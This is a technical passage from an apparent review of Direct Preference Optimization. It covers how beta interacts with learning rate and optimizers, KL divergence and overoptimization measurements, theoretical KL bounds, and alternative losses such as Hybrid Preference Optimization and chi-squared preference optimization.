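The coupling also means that loss curves at different betas can't be compared, because the loss on a pair depends only on the product of beta and the margin. A margin of 100 at beta 0.01 and a margin of 50 at beta 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313, although the policy at beta 0.01 has moved twice as far on that pair. In the HelpSteer3 sweep, a pair with the mean margin would have a loss of 0.58 at beta 0.002 and 0.39 at beta 0.01, even though the mean margin was larger at 0.002.

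Kruzhilov constructed a striking example by training Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback with two settings. One had a beta of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, and the other had twice the beta and half the learning rate. Under SGD, each step changes the margin in proportion to the learning rate times beta, so both runs slow down at about the same value of beta × Delta. The results after six epochs are averages over four seeds:

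| | Beta 0.01 | Beta 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 0.521 | 0.522 |
| KL per token | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 48.6 | 62.4 |
| IFEval, strict, by prompt | 78.2 | 79.8 |

The losses are practically identical, but one policy is almost three times as far from the reference and does much worse on AlpacaEval. (The judge was Qwen2.5-14B, so the scores are not comparable with those of the 2024 sweep.)

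The losses don't always match this closely. On HH-RLHF, an older and noisier preference dataset, Kruzhilov tried betas of 0.005 and 0.015 with matched learning rates, and the training losses ended at 0.62 and 0.53. He attributes the gap to changes in the size of the margin's gradient during training, which the matching argument treats as fixed. A similar pair of runs on HelpSteer3 had nearly equal losses and a tenfold difference in KL, but that comparison used a single seed, and the smaller KL was only 0.008 nats per token.

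Under SGD, a learning rate proportional to 1/beta removes the coupling between beta and step size by cancelling the beta in front of the sigmoid. In every comparison that Kruzhilov made this way, across three datasets and three models, the smaller beta ended with the higher KL. If the learning rate is fixed, changing beta under SGD also changes the step size.

The order of tuning can matter for the same reason. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* describes a common procedure of choosing the learning rate with beta fixed at 0.2, then varying beta at that learning rate. With SGD, this would favor betas near 0.2, because the learning rate would already suit them.

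### The centered-softplus loss

Kruzhilov proposes building the correction into the loss itself:

`loss = (1/beta) × log((1 + e^(−beta × Delta)) / 2)`

This is the standard DPO loss minus log 2, all divided by beta. Neither change affects which policy minimizes it. The function has the name centered softplus, and Kruzhilov took it from earlier work on neural networks. Its gradient with respect to the margin is

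`gradient = −sigmoid(−beta × Delta)`

The gradient is no longer multiplied by beta, so it starts at −1/2 for every beta. The beta inside the sigmoid remains and still determines how soon a pair loses its weight. Under the stopping model, this loss gives a margin proportional to 1/beta, with no dead zone or peak.

Subtracting log 2 makes the loss zero when the margin is zero. It also keeps the loss finite as beta approaches zero, where it becomes −Delta/2. At that limit, a pair keeps its full weight however large its margin, and the loss has no lower bound. Only the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and the end of training then limit how far the policy moves. In Kruzhilov's comparison, the run with beta at zero was the least stable, and he does not recommend zero as a default.

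With SGD, the new loss, centered softplus, should behave exactly like standard DPO with a rescaled learning rate, and Kruzhilov's results support this. On HelpSteer3, with eight seeds for each loss, the length-controlled AlpacaEval scores were 54.7 for standard DPO and 55.5 for centered softplus, and no benchmark showed a significant difference. Centered softplus lets a developer change beta without also changing the step size, but Kruzhilov does not claim that it produces better models than a well-tuned DPO run.

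DPO losses in existing logs can also be converted by subtracting log 2 (0.693) and dividing by beta. The two UltraFeedback losses above become −17.2 and −8.6, which makes the difference between the runs obvious. Kruzhilov says that this makes losses comparable across betas, but that holds only while beta × Delta is small. The converted loss cannot fall below −0.693/beta. At beta 0.1 this limit is −6.9, a value that the converted loss at beta 0.01 reaches with a margin of about 14.

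A lower converted loss doesn't mean a better model either, since the run at −17.2 had the worse benchmark scores. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) likewise found no strong relationship between the ordinary DPO loss and how often a judge preferred the model's summaries.

### How much AdamW hides

Few developers train language models with plain SGD. Hugging Face's TRL library uses AdamW by default for DPO. Rafailov and colleagues used RMSprop in the original DPO experiments, and *β-DPO* (2024), which adjusts beta during training, used Adam. These optimizers divide each parameter's update by a running estimate of that parameter's typical gradient size, so if beta multiplies every gradient by the same factor, the factor cancels.

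The cancellation is not perfect, because the optimizer adds a small constant called epsilon, usually 10⁻⁸, to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024), a study of how training settings carry over between model sizes, explains that epsilon takes over once gradients become smaller than it. Kruzhilov applies this to DPO and writes the size of Adam's update as

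`learning rate × m / (s + epsilon/beta)`

Here m is the running average of a parameter's gradient and s is its running root mean square, both divided by beta. When beta is large compared with epsilon/s, beta has almost no effect on the step. When beta equals epsilon/s, the step is half its normal size, and for much smaller betas the step shrinks in proportion to beta, as with SGD.

Kruzhilov estimates from training logs that the halfway point for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback is a beta of about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ at the start of training. For Mamba-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model with a different architecture, it is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ on HH-RLHF. Both thresholds fall as the gradients grow later in training. According to Kruzhilov, a larger epsilon or gradient clipping would raise them. At a beta of 0.01, the Qwen model's first steps would shrink by less than 0.01%. Smaller first steps are therefore unlikely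 to explain the differences between runs in performance sweeps that use Adam and ordinary betas.

Kruzhilov's own AdamW runs with standard DPO used far smaller betas. He trained Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback for six epochs at betas of 10⁻⁸, 7 × 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³, with five seeds each. The policies at the three smallest betas stayed close to the reference, while the policy at 10⁻³ clearly learned. A second set of runs with twice the learning rate showed the same pattern. These experiments show that AdamW does not hide the effect completely, but they don't test for a peak between 0.01 and 0.2, the range most developers use.

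Epsilon may not fully explain why those policies hardly moved. By Kruzhilov's formula, the steps at beta 10⁻⁶ should have started at about 60% of their normal size and reached about 96% by the end. That reduction seems too small to keep a policy near the reference for six epochs. One possible explanation is that the formula uses an average over all trainable parameters, and many may have gradients far below the average.

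The same formula implies another effect of Adam, which matters more at ordinary values of beta. The running estimate s includes the sigmoid weight of the pairs, so when most pairs lose weight at the same time, m and s shrink together and the steps stay about as large as before. The DPO loss restrains the policy through its shrinking gradient, so Adam probably weakens that restraint until the gradients are small enough for epsilon to matter.

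Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with AdamW at beta 0.1, and the margin reached 1,540 nats after 2,000 steps. A pair with that margin has a gradient weight of about 10⁻⁶⁷, so its own gradient could not have produced the margin in any realistic time under plain gradient descent. They treat Adam as a change in the speed of training and use one fitted constant to account for both Adam and the influence of other pairs.

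Their label-noise experiment suggests that disagreement in the data can restrain the policy much more than the fading gradient does. With beta fixed at 0.1, the final margin was 1,041 with clean labels, and it fell to 114, 97 and 64 when they flipped 5%, 10% and 20% of the labels.

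## Measured KL and quality at seven settings of beta

As training moves a policy further from the reference model, the quality of its responses often rises and then falls, while the training objective keeps improving. Researchers call this overoptimization. In RLHF, the usual explanation is that the policy learns to exploit errors in the reward model. DPO has no separate reward model. To test whether it also overoptimizes, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) measured KL divergence and quality together.

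They trained Pythia models, a family of open research models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. After supervised fine-tuning, each model made one pass over about 92,000 preference pairs from the TL;DR dataset, or about 720 updates in batches of 128. Each size ran at seven betas with each of three losses:

- DPO: `−log sigmoid(beta × Delta)`
- IPO: `(beta × Delta − 1)²`
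- SLiC: `max(0, 1 − beta × Delta)`

The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, but more and more slowly. The SLiC loss stops falling once the margin reaches 1/beta, which is 10 at a beta of 0.1. The IPO loss is lowest at that same margin and rises beyond it, which moves the policy back if it overshoots.

During and after training, the models wrote summaries for 256 held-out posts. Rafailov and colleagues estimated the KL divergence on these posts, and GPT-4 judged whether each summary was better than the one in the dataset. With 256 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Each configuration also had only one training run, so small differences between checkpoints mean little.

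### The rise and fall of the win rate

For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. The 6.9B runs with the weakest constraints peaked after about a quarter of the data, then got worse while their KL kept climbing. No pair had appeared twice by then, so repeated data can't explain the decline. The timing probably depends on the training recipe, since the learning rate warmed up over the first 150 updates and the peak came at around update 180.

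Rafailov and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained Google's Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset with DPO and SLiC. Seeing it across models and losses is better evidence than any single curve.

The implicit reward's accuracy did not indicate when quality had peaked, and for DPO and SLiC it had little or no correlation with the win rate. The average log ratio of the preferred responses was more informative. If those responses resemble samples from the reference model, the negative of this average approximates the forward KL, and the win rate rose and fell with that quantity too. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that the preferred responses' likelihood must fall somewhat for quality to improve, but their data show only that the two occurred together.

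At the same settings, the 1B model reached a much higher KL than the larger models, scored far lower and began to overoptimize almost immediately. In RLHF experiments, by contrast, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL when optimized against the same reward model. A likely reason for the difference is that a DPO policy also supplies its own implicit reward, so a smaller policy has a cruder reward. In the Pythia runs, the 1B model's log ratios followed response length much more closely than those of the larger models.

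IPO ended at a lower KL than DPO for the same beta, and the 6.9B model showed little or no overoptimization under IPO. But the same beta constrains the policy differently under different losses, and the IPO runs may have ended before reaching the point where quality falls. SLiC stops increasing the margin at the same value as IPO, yet it behaved much like DPO. This suggests that IPO's pull on the margin back towards the target when it overshoots matters more than the fact that it stops increasing the margin there.

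### How quality can fall without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the loss constrains the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference model gives A and B equal probability. One annotator prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. The DPO loss is then lowest whenever the policy also gives A and B equal probability, even if it gives almost all of its probability to C, which no annotator has judged.

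They also trained a small recurrent network on a single preference between two action sequences. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the training data, with similar trends at betas of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. Repeated DPO runs moved it to different sequences, as expected if the loss doesn't determine where the probability goes.

### What the fitted curve establishes

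Gao and colleagues had used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. When they optimized a policy against a smaller model with reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed

`R(d) = d × (a − b × log d)`

Here R is the gain over the starting policy, d is the square root of the KL divergence from it, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The first term makes quality rise with distance, and the second eventually reverses the gain. Rafailov and colleagues replaced the gold reward with GPT-4 win rates and found that the formula fit their runs well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL.

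However, a quadratic in d fitted about as well. Gao and colleagues had found that form for best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. The DPO data therefore support a hump-shaped curve but don't distinguish between the two formulas.

The choice between the logarithmic curve and a quadratic that also starts at zero matters when d is far above its value at the peak. The logarithmic curve R(d) peaks where its slope is zero, at log d = a/b − 1. If u is d divided by its value at the peak, the gain as a share of the best gain is u × (1 − log u) for the logarithmic curve and u × (2 − u) for the quadratic.

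| KL relative to the peak | Logarithmic curve | Quadratic in d |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 85% | 75% |
| Half | 95% | 91% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 92% | 83% |
| Four times | 61% | 0% |

On both curves, quality falls fairly little when KL is half or twice its best value, but it falls much more at four times the best value than at a quarter of it.

Neither curve is reliable close to the reference model. The logarithmic curve has an infinite slope at zero KL, and both curves start at a gain of zero, whereas an SFT model already wins some comparisons. The DPO curve was also fitted to finished runs, so a developer can't use it to predict where a new run will peak without first measuring part of that run. By contrast, Gao and colleagues fitted their best-of-n formula to data up to about 6 nats and correctly predicted the results up to about 10.

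### How one beta leads to different KL divergences

In the Pythia experiments, the KL at a given beta depended on the number of updates, the size of the model and the loss. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) shows how large such differences can be in experiments on Chinese-to-English translation. DPO-D, one of its methods, extends DPO to also learn from pairs that count as ties.

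| Method | Beta | KL | BLEU (overlap with human translation) | Length relative to human translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.1 | 174.1 | 7.2 | 3.01 |
| DPO | 1.2 | 32.0 | 22.4 | 1.09 |
| DPO | 1.55 | 29.0 | 21.9 | 1.13 |
| DPO-D with ties | 0.4 | 17.0 | 22.5 | 1.11 |
| DPO-D with ties | 1.0 | 10.1 | 22.3 | 1.12 |

For DPO alone, a larger beta gave a smaller KL, as the derivation implies. But DPO-D at a beta of 0.4 stayed closer to the reference model than DPO did at 1.55, with similar translation quality. DPO did very badly here at the default beta of 0.1, although that model scored slightly higher than the other four on BLEURT, another automatic metric.

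Part of the KL of 174 at beta 0.1 comes from length, since the model wrote translations three times as long as the human ones. Dividing each KL by the length ratio gives 58 at beta 0.1 and 29 at beta 1.2, so the gap shrinks from more than fivefold to twofold.

Length doesn't fully explain the differences in KL and win rate, though. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that DPO runs with an added length penalty at betas of 0.01 and 0.05 produced responses as long on average as those from runs at beta 0.5, but had significantly higher KL and win rates. Rafailov and colleagues tried the same penalty on the 2.8B Pythia model. It changed the win rate at a given KL, lowering it when KL was low, and did not prevent overoptimization.

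### Comparison with the SGD sweep

Rafailov and colleagues found that the final KL clearly rose as beta fell and the constraint weakened, for every loss. But in Kruzhilov's sweep with SGD, KL peaked at a beta of about 0.0025 and was lower on either side. Much of the disagreement comes from the different ranges of beta tested. Rafailov and colleagues used betas of 0.01 to 0.5 with the small recurrent network, which are all above Kruzhilov's peak, as are the values in the length study.

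The optimizer probably accounts for the rest. The Pythia runs used RMSprop, which largely cancels beta's effect on the size of each update, so beta mainly limits how far the policy moves from the reference model.

The difference in training length should have had the opposite effect. Kruzhilov's runs took about 9,000 updates, more than twelve times as many as the Pythia runs. In the single-pair equation of Xu and colleagues, shorter training under SGD moves the peak to a larger beta, so a reversed order should have been more likely in short runs. This explanation still needs a direct test at ordinary betas.

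### Choosing a KL budget

A KL budget is a limit on how far the policy may move from the reference model. In reinforcement learning experiments, Gao and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty made the gold reward level off earlier but did not improve it at any given KL, so the penalty acted like early stopping. If DPO behaves similarly, a developer could reach the same point with a larger beta or fewer updates. Rafailov and colleagues did not test this separately, but the hump persisted when they plotted intermediate and final checkpoints together.

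A KL budget chosen for one task may not suit another. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* reports that almost all French-to-English translation models with a KL above 30 exploited the training signal at the expense of quality, but a Chinese-to-English model with a KL of 68 did not.

The amount of data should also affect the budget. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive how the two should grow together. In their model, the rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation sigma, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the average gain over the starting policy satisfies

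`gain ≤ sigma × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))`

The K in this formula limits how strongly the policy can favor high-reward responses. The other term reflects the data, since M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a prompt. The best of n normal draws is only about sigma × √(2 log n) above the average. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), raising it further can't increase the maximum gain, so K should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

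With 92,000 comparisons and p equal to 1, that threshold is 12.1 nats. Ten times as much data would add 2.3 nats and raise the maximum gain by only 9%. If p were 0.001, the threshold for the original dataset would be 5.2 nats. Because p is an idealization and there is no obvious way to measure it, the formula is more useful for scaling a budget that already works than for setting a new one.

If the assumptions about rewards and data hold, the upper bound applies to any policy that learns from the comparisons, including one trained with DPO. The result that a policy can come close to the bound does not cover DPO, because it relies on a specially chosen set of comparisons and a policy that maximizes an explicit reward estimate within a fixed KL limit.

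Aouad and colleagues did not use DPO either. They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used them to select or reweight responses from a fixed model. The best gold reward grew roughly with the square root of log M, which explained 95% to 99% of its variation. This supports the prediction for the peak's height, but they did not fit a law for the KL at which it occurs.

DPO also seems to use KL inefficiently. The DPO translation models with good BLEU scores had KLs of about 30 nats. Under the formula, a budget that large would be worthwhile only with about 5 trillion comparisons, even if p were 1. Much of that divergence probably came from changes that didn't affect quality. Gao and colleagues likewise found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling, and they advise against using KL to compare how much different methods optimize.

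The practical way to set a budget for a DPO run is therefore to measure KL and quality at several checkpoints, starting well before the end of the first epoch. When two checkpoints score about the same, the one with the lower KL is safer, because on both fitted curves a large overshoot in KL lowers quality more than an equally large shortfall.

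## Why a large beta does not guarantee a small KL divergence

A larger beta usually keeps the policy closer to the reference model, but it does not guarantee that the policy will stay within a KL budget. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, observed the usual effect with several DPO-like losses on a summarization task. However, the DPO loss depends only on the responses in the dataset. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, proved that a policy can therefore fit the preferences almost perfectly and still have an infinite KL divergence from the reference model.

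### A policy that fits the rewards and still drifts

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 50% each and never produces the third. Suppose also that the first two both have a true reward of zero. The best policy under the RLHF objective is then the reference model itself.

Rafailov and colleagues used a similar example, but Song and colleagues add an assumption that makes such an example harder to construct. They assume that the policy's implicit reward is accurate in absolute terms, on average over responses sampled from the reference model, whereas the loss fixes only the difference between two rewards.

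Now let the implicit reward be too low by 0.01 for both of the first two responses. The implicit reward is beta times a log ratio, so each probability is too low by a factor of exp(−0.01/beta). Probabilities must sum to one, and the remainder goes to the third response:

`leftover probability = 1 − exp(−error / beta)`

| Beta | Probability of the third response | KL if the reference gives it zero | KL if the reference gives it one in a billion |
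|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | infinite | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | infinite | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 63% | infinite | 12.4 |

The two errors are equal, so they cancel and the margin is zero. This is the correct margin for two equally good responses, and the DPO loss is already at its minimum.

A larger beta reduces the leak in this table because the table fixes the error at 0.01, which training does not do. A shared error of 1 at beta 1 would also leave the loss unchanged, and it would move 63% of the probability to the third response.

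Real language models give every possible response some probability, so the KL is never infinite, but it can still be large. Song and colleagues show this with a second construction, in which no response has zero probability. Suppose the reference model produces one response once in 100 million samples. Apart from a constant that cancels in every pair, the implicit reward is 100 too high for that response and exact for all others. The root-mean-square error over reference samples is only 0.01. Yet at beta 1, ten times the usual default, the policy gives almost all of its probability to that response. The reverse KL is about 18 nats and the forward KL about 82.

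Their positive result for DPO has the same weakness. The policy's shortfall on the RLHF objective is at most proportional to C times the typical reward error, where C is the largest factor by which any policy could exceed the reference model's probability for a response. If the reference model gives a paragraph a log-probability of −120, C is at least 10⁵², so the bound is finite but too large to be useful.

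These worst cases prove that policies of this kind can fit well, but they don't show how often training produces them.

### What a bounded reward guarantees

In online RLHF, the KL penalty applies to responses that the current policy has just written. Song and colleagues show that if the reward model's scores lie between −R′ and R′, the best policy satisfies

`KL(policy ‖ reference) ≤ 2R′ / beta`

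The best policy must score at least as well on the objective as the reference model, whose KL is zero. Beta times the best policy's KL therefore can't exceed its gain in reward over the reference model, which is at most 2R′.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail in the same way if its reward model gave the third response an unbounded score. Developers commonly prevent this by clipping or normalizing rewards. DPO's implicit reward has no such natural limit, because the log ratio can become very large wherever the reference probability is tiny.

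The RLHF bound is loose, though. With R′ at 1 and beta at 0.1, the bound is 20 nats. If the reference model gives the best-scoring responses 1% of its probability in total, moving all the probability to them gives a KL divergence of only 4.6 nats. Even in the worst case for these settings, where the best responses appear about four times in 100 million samples from the reference model, the divergence is only 16 nats.

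The bound would also have been little help in the experiments by Song and colleagues. They used a beta of 0.05, and their reward model gave one policy an average score of 2.5, so R′ was at least 2.5 and the bound was at least 100 nats. They measured a KL of 69 for DPO on the same task.

### The offline penalty and the true KL

Tang and colleagues identify the penalty that DPO does apply. Close to the reference model, where beta × Delta is small, the loss for one pair is approximately

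`log 2 − (beta × Delta)/2 + (beta × Delta)²/8`

The second term raises the margin, and the third, called the offline regularization, pulls it back towards zero. The gradient of the reverse KL has nearly the same form, since it equals the gradient of half the squared log ratio, averaged over the policy's own samples. So the two penalties differ mainly in which samples they use to measure the discrepancy. In the three-response example, the margin and the offline penalty are both zero, whatever the KL.

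Tang and colleagues built a one-dimensional example to show that reducing the offline penalty need not reduce the KL penalty. The reference model and the data distribution are each a mixture of three bell curves, and the policy is the reference model shifted sideways by an adjustable amount. Both penalties are zero when the shift is zero, but the offline penalty has other local minima at shifts well away from zero. Gradient descent can settle in one of these while the KL stays high. The example leaves out the preference term, so it gives little indication of how often this happens in DPO.

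Tang and colleagues also tracked the KL and the offline penalty while training language models to summarize with the squared IPO loss. At large betas, the two rose together. At small betas, the penalty grew quickly and the relationship became much weaker. Where the two rose together, the KL ranged from about 0.3 to 32 and the penalty from about 0.03 to 3.2. They conclude that the KL varies far more and is therefore hard to control through the penalty. The KL does vary more in absolute terms, but both quantities grew a hundredfold, so the weaker relationship at small betas is better evidence that the penalty is a poor control on the KL.

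In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) question the derivation of the DPO loss. They derive exactly the same loss from an altered objective in which the KL sum runs over only the responses in the dataset. The loss alone therefore doesn't determine whether the KL penalty covers all responses or only those in the dataset.

The altered penalty can also become negative, which favors policies that make the dataset's responses less likely. Each response contributes policy × log(policy/reference), which is negative when the policy's probability is below the reference's and lowest when the ratio is 1/e. In the full KL, other responses gain the probability that these lose, and their terms keep the total from dropping below zero. The partial sum leaves those terms out. Pipano and colleagues prove that the best policy under the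 altered objective gives each of the dataset's responses at most 37% of its reference probability, provided that some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. That condition almost always holds when each prompt has two labeled responses.

### Where the lost probability goes

The KL divergence depends heavily on which responses gain probability. If a policy raises one response from 45% to 90% and shrinks all others in proportion, the reverse KL is about 0.45 nats. If it instead gives 90% to a response that the reference model produces once in a billion samples, the reverse KL is about 18 nats.

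Researchers disagree about which of these is typical. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that when a small Pythia model was trained on Anthropic's HH data, preferred and rejected responses both lost probability, while outputs that were already likely gained it. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) has a theorem that suggests the same pattern. *Rethinking DPO* (2025), however, reports a shift towards out-of-distribution responses. These accounts may be compatible, since an output can be likely under the model and still look nothing like the responses in the dataset.

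Moving probability away from the dataset can even be desirable. Song and colleagues simulated a problem with 100 responses, each described by 16 numerical features, and gave DPO preferences over only half of them. The preferred responses lost probability during training, but the best response, which was not in the data, gained probability because DPO had learned from the shared features what made a response good. When they repeated the experiment with 500 unrelated responses, so that learning about one gave no information about another, the unseen responses still gained probability, but DPO had no information about which of them were good. Language models presumably fall between these extremes.

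### Hybrid Preference Optimization

The most direct repair is to put the missing KL term back. Song and colleagues do this in Hybrid Preference Optimization:

`loss = DPO loss + lambda × KL(policy ‖ reference)`

At each step, the algorithm computes the ordinary DPO loss on a batch of preference pairs. It then samples two new responses per prompt from the current policy and computes the log ratio of policy to reference for each. The update makes the response with the larger log ratio less likely and the other one more likely, in proportion to the difference between the two log ratios. The method doesn't require a reward model or labels for the new responses.

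In theory, lambda should be just large enough to keep the KL below 2R′/beta. R′ is unknown in practice, so lambda becomes another setting to tune, and the method penalizes the KL without enforcing a particular limit.

Song and colleagues tested it on the TL;DR summarization data with Pythia models, using a beta of 0.05 for both methods and a lambda of 0.0001. The results are averages over three seeds:

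| Model | Method | KL | Win rate (GPT-4 as judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 44.90 | 42.17% |
| Pythia 1.4B | Hybrid Preference Optimization | 27.07 | 46.44% |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 68.95 | 44.39% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Hybrid Preference Optimization | 48.98 | 50.50% |

The KL fell by 40% for the 1.4B model and 29% for the 2.8B model. The difference in win rate is convincing for the 2.8B model, but about twice its standard error for the 1.4B model. When the 2.8B model was trained for five epochs, the added term also limited the growth in KL that came with repeated passes over the data.

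Even so, 49 nats is a lot for these summaries, which had at most 53 tokens. That is at least 0.9 nats per token, close to the highest value in Kruzhilov's sweep.

The experiment also ran DPO at only one beta. A larger beta or an earlier checkpoint might have both lowered the KL and raised the win rate. A fair test would compare the two methods at equal KL. Without that comparison, the results show that the added term limits the KL, but not that it works better than raising beta or using an earlier checkpoint.

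The chat results are harder to interpret because Hybrid Preference Optimization also had a penalty on response length in this experiment, which could account for some of the difference between it and DPO. Song and colleagues trained the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback. The length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score was 26.0 before training, 28.4 after DPO and 30.7 after the hybrid method. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored from 1 to 10, the score was 8.10 before training, 7.75 after DPO and 8.09 after the hybrid method.

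Generating fresh samples slows training. Summarization took four to five hours, compared with one to two for DPO, and chat took 18 hours, compared with three. Song and colleagues say the method preserves DPO's efficiency, which is fair for memory but not for time. They also report that its win rate remains below that of online RLHF, so the missing KL term probably explains only part of DPO's disadvantage.

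### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is too weak a penalty even when the algorithm applies it correctly. Their method, chi-squared preference optimization, needs no new samples and changes one line of the DPO loss. If z is the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference's, DPO compares log z for the two responses. The new loss compares z + log z:

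`phi(z) = z + log z`

`loss = −log sigmoid(clip(beta × (phi(z_preferred) − phi(z_rejected))))`

The clip keeps the difference between −2R and 2R, where true rewards lie between 0 and R.

The extra z comes from adding a chi-squared divergence penalty to the RLHF objective alongside the KL penalty. Apart from constants, the chi-squared divergence is the average of z over the policy's samples, while the KL is the average of log z. In the three-response example, with beta at 0.1 and a reference probability of one in a billion, the KL is 1.7 but the average of z is about 9 million. Huang and colleagues keep the KL term because a chi-squared penalty alone can make some probabilities exactly zero, in which case the DPO derivation fails.

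With rewards between 0 and 1 and a beta of 0.1, the optimal policy under the mixed penalty can make a response at most about 11 times more likely than the reference model does, up to a constant factor, compared with 22,000 times under the KL penalty alone.

One of their examples, with four responses and n preference pairs, shows why this matters when data are scarce. A safe response has a reference probability of one half and a reward of 0.5. Two rare responses each have a probability of 1/(2n), one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. The fourth response has the remaining probability and a reward of 0. The dataset may well contain neither rare response, in which case the learner can't tell which one is good and may guess wrong.

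Suppose n = 10, beta = 0.1 and the learner guesses wrong. DPO then gives 94% of its probability to the bad rare response, for an expected reward of about 0.03, compared with 0.30 for the reference model. The chi-squared policy gives the bad response 26% and the safe one 72%, for an expected reward of 0.36. Raising beta to 0.5 increases DPO's expected reward to about 0.33 in this small case, but Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to prove that, in general, no choice of beta gives DPO a comparable guarantee.

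The guarantee for their own method compares the trained policy with any other policy. With high probability, and up to constant factors, the shortfall in expected reward is at most

`V × e^(2R) × √(C × L / n) + beta × C + V² × e^(4R) × L / (beta × n)`

C is the average of z for the comparison policy, over that policy's own samples, and measures how well the data cover that policy. L grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies, and V limits how far the implicit rewards of any two responses can differ. The second term becomes large when beta is too large, and the third when beta is too small. With a well-chosen beta, only the first term matters.

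C concerns only the comparison policy, whereas the corresponding number for DPO depends on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent. But C is at least e raised to the comparison policy's KL divergence from the reference model, so it exceeds 22,000 when that divergence is 10 nats. With a dataset the size of TL;DR, the guarantee is therefore informative only for comparison policies very close to the reference.

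The leak in the three-response example would not change the new loss either, because the first two responses have the same z and their phi terms cancel. The guarantee excludes the leaking policy by assuming that V limits the implicit rewards of all possible responses, including those outside the dataset, but clipping in training acts only on the pairs in the dataset. The assumption restricts the policy much more with phi than with a logarithm. With V at 2 and beta at 0.1, the third response's implicit reward exceeds the others' by about 1.8 under DPO, which is within the limit, and by about 9.5 million under the new method.

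Huang and colleagues tested the method on TL;DR with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and three seeds, using GPT-4o as judge:

| Beta | Epochs | Chi-squared win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the best setting for each method, the difference between the chi-squared loss and DPO is well within the noise. But the chi-squared loss is less sensitive to poor settings, which matters to a developer who can't run a sweep. Its measured KL was also significantly lower than DPO's at the same beta.

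The same beta does not have quite the same strength in both losses, though. At z = 1, phi changes twice as fast with the log ratio as the logarithm alone, so at the start of training the new loss behaves like DPO with twice the beta. That factor of two could explain part of the difference in KL, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between win rates of 51.6% and 0.5%.

### Cheaper constraints on the dataset's responses

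Other researchers have tried to avoid both fresh samples and a new divergence by specifying what the loss leaves undetermined about each pair. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, point out that a target for the margin gives only one equation for two unknown probabilities. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 2% and the rejected one 1%, and the target at beta 1 is a preference of 10 to 1. The policy must then make the preferred response 20 times as likely as the rejected one. Probabilities of 40% and 2% meet the target, and so do 0.4% and 0.02%.

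Asadi and colleagues fix this by adding a second equation. One version keeps the sum of the two log-probabilities at its reference value, which in this example gives the preferred response a probability of 6.3% and the rejected one 0.32%. Under this constraint, the preferred response must gain probability and the rejected one must lose it. Training penalizes violations of the constraint but does not rule them out. They report better MT-Bench scores than DPO for models of up to 13 billion parameters.

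Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, split the DPO loss into a part that uses the preference labels and a regularizer that does not. In principle, the regularizer should cover every possible response, but standard DPO estimates it from the labeled pairs alone. Sampling more responses would help, but Guo et al. estimate that sampling takes 10 to 100 times as much compute as training. Instead, they treat all unlabeled responses as a single "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labeled ones. Comparing the labeled responses with this aggregate prevents the labeled responses from all losing probability together.

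Pipano and colleagues also change the link function, but to address the opposite problem from Huang and colleagues. Their loss, SquaredPO, replaces log z with (log z)/z, which amounts to dividing beta by z. Beta therefore rises for responses that have become less likely, whereas the chi-squared loss acts most strongly on those that have become more likely. They report that SquaredPO is competitive with DPO and that preferred responses lose less probability.

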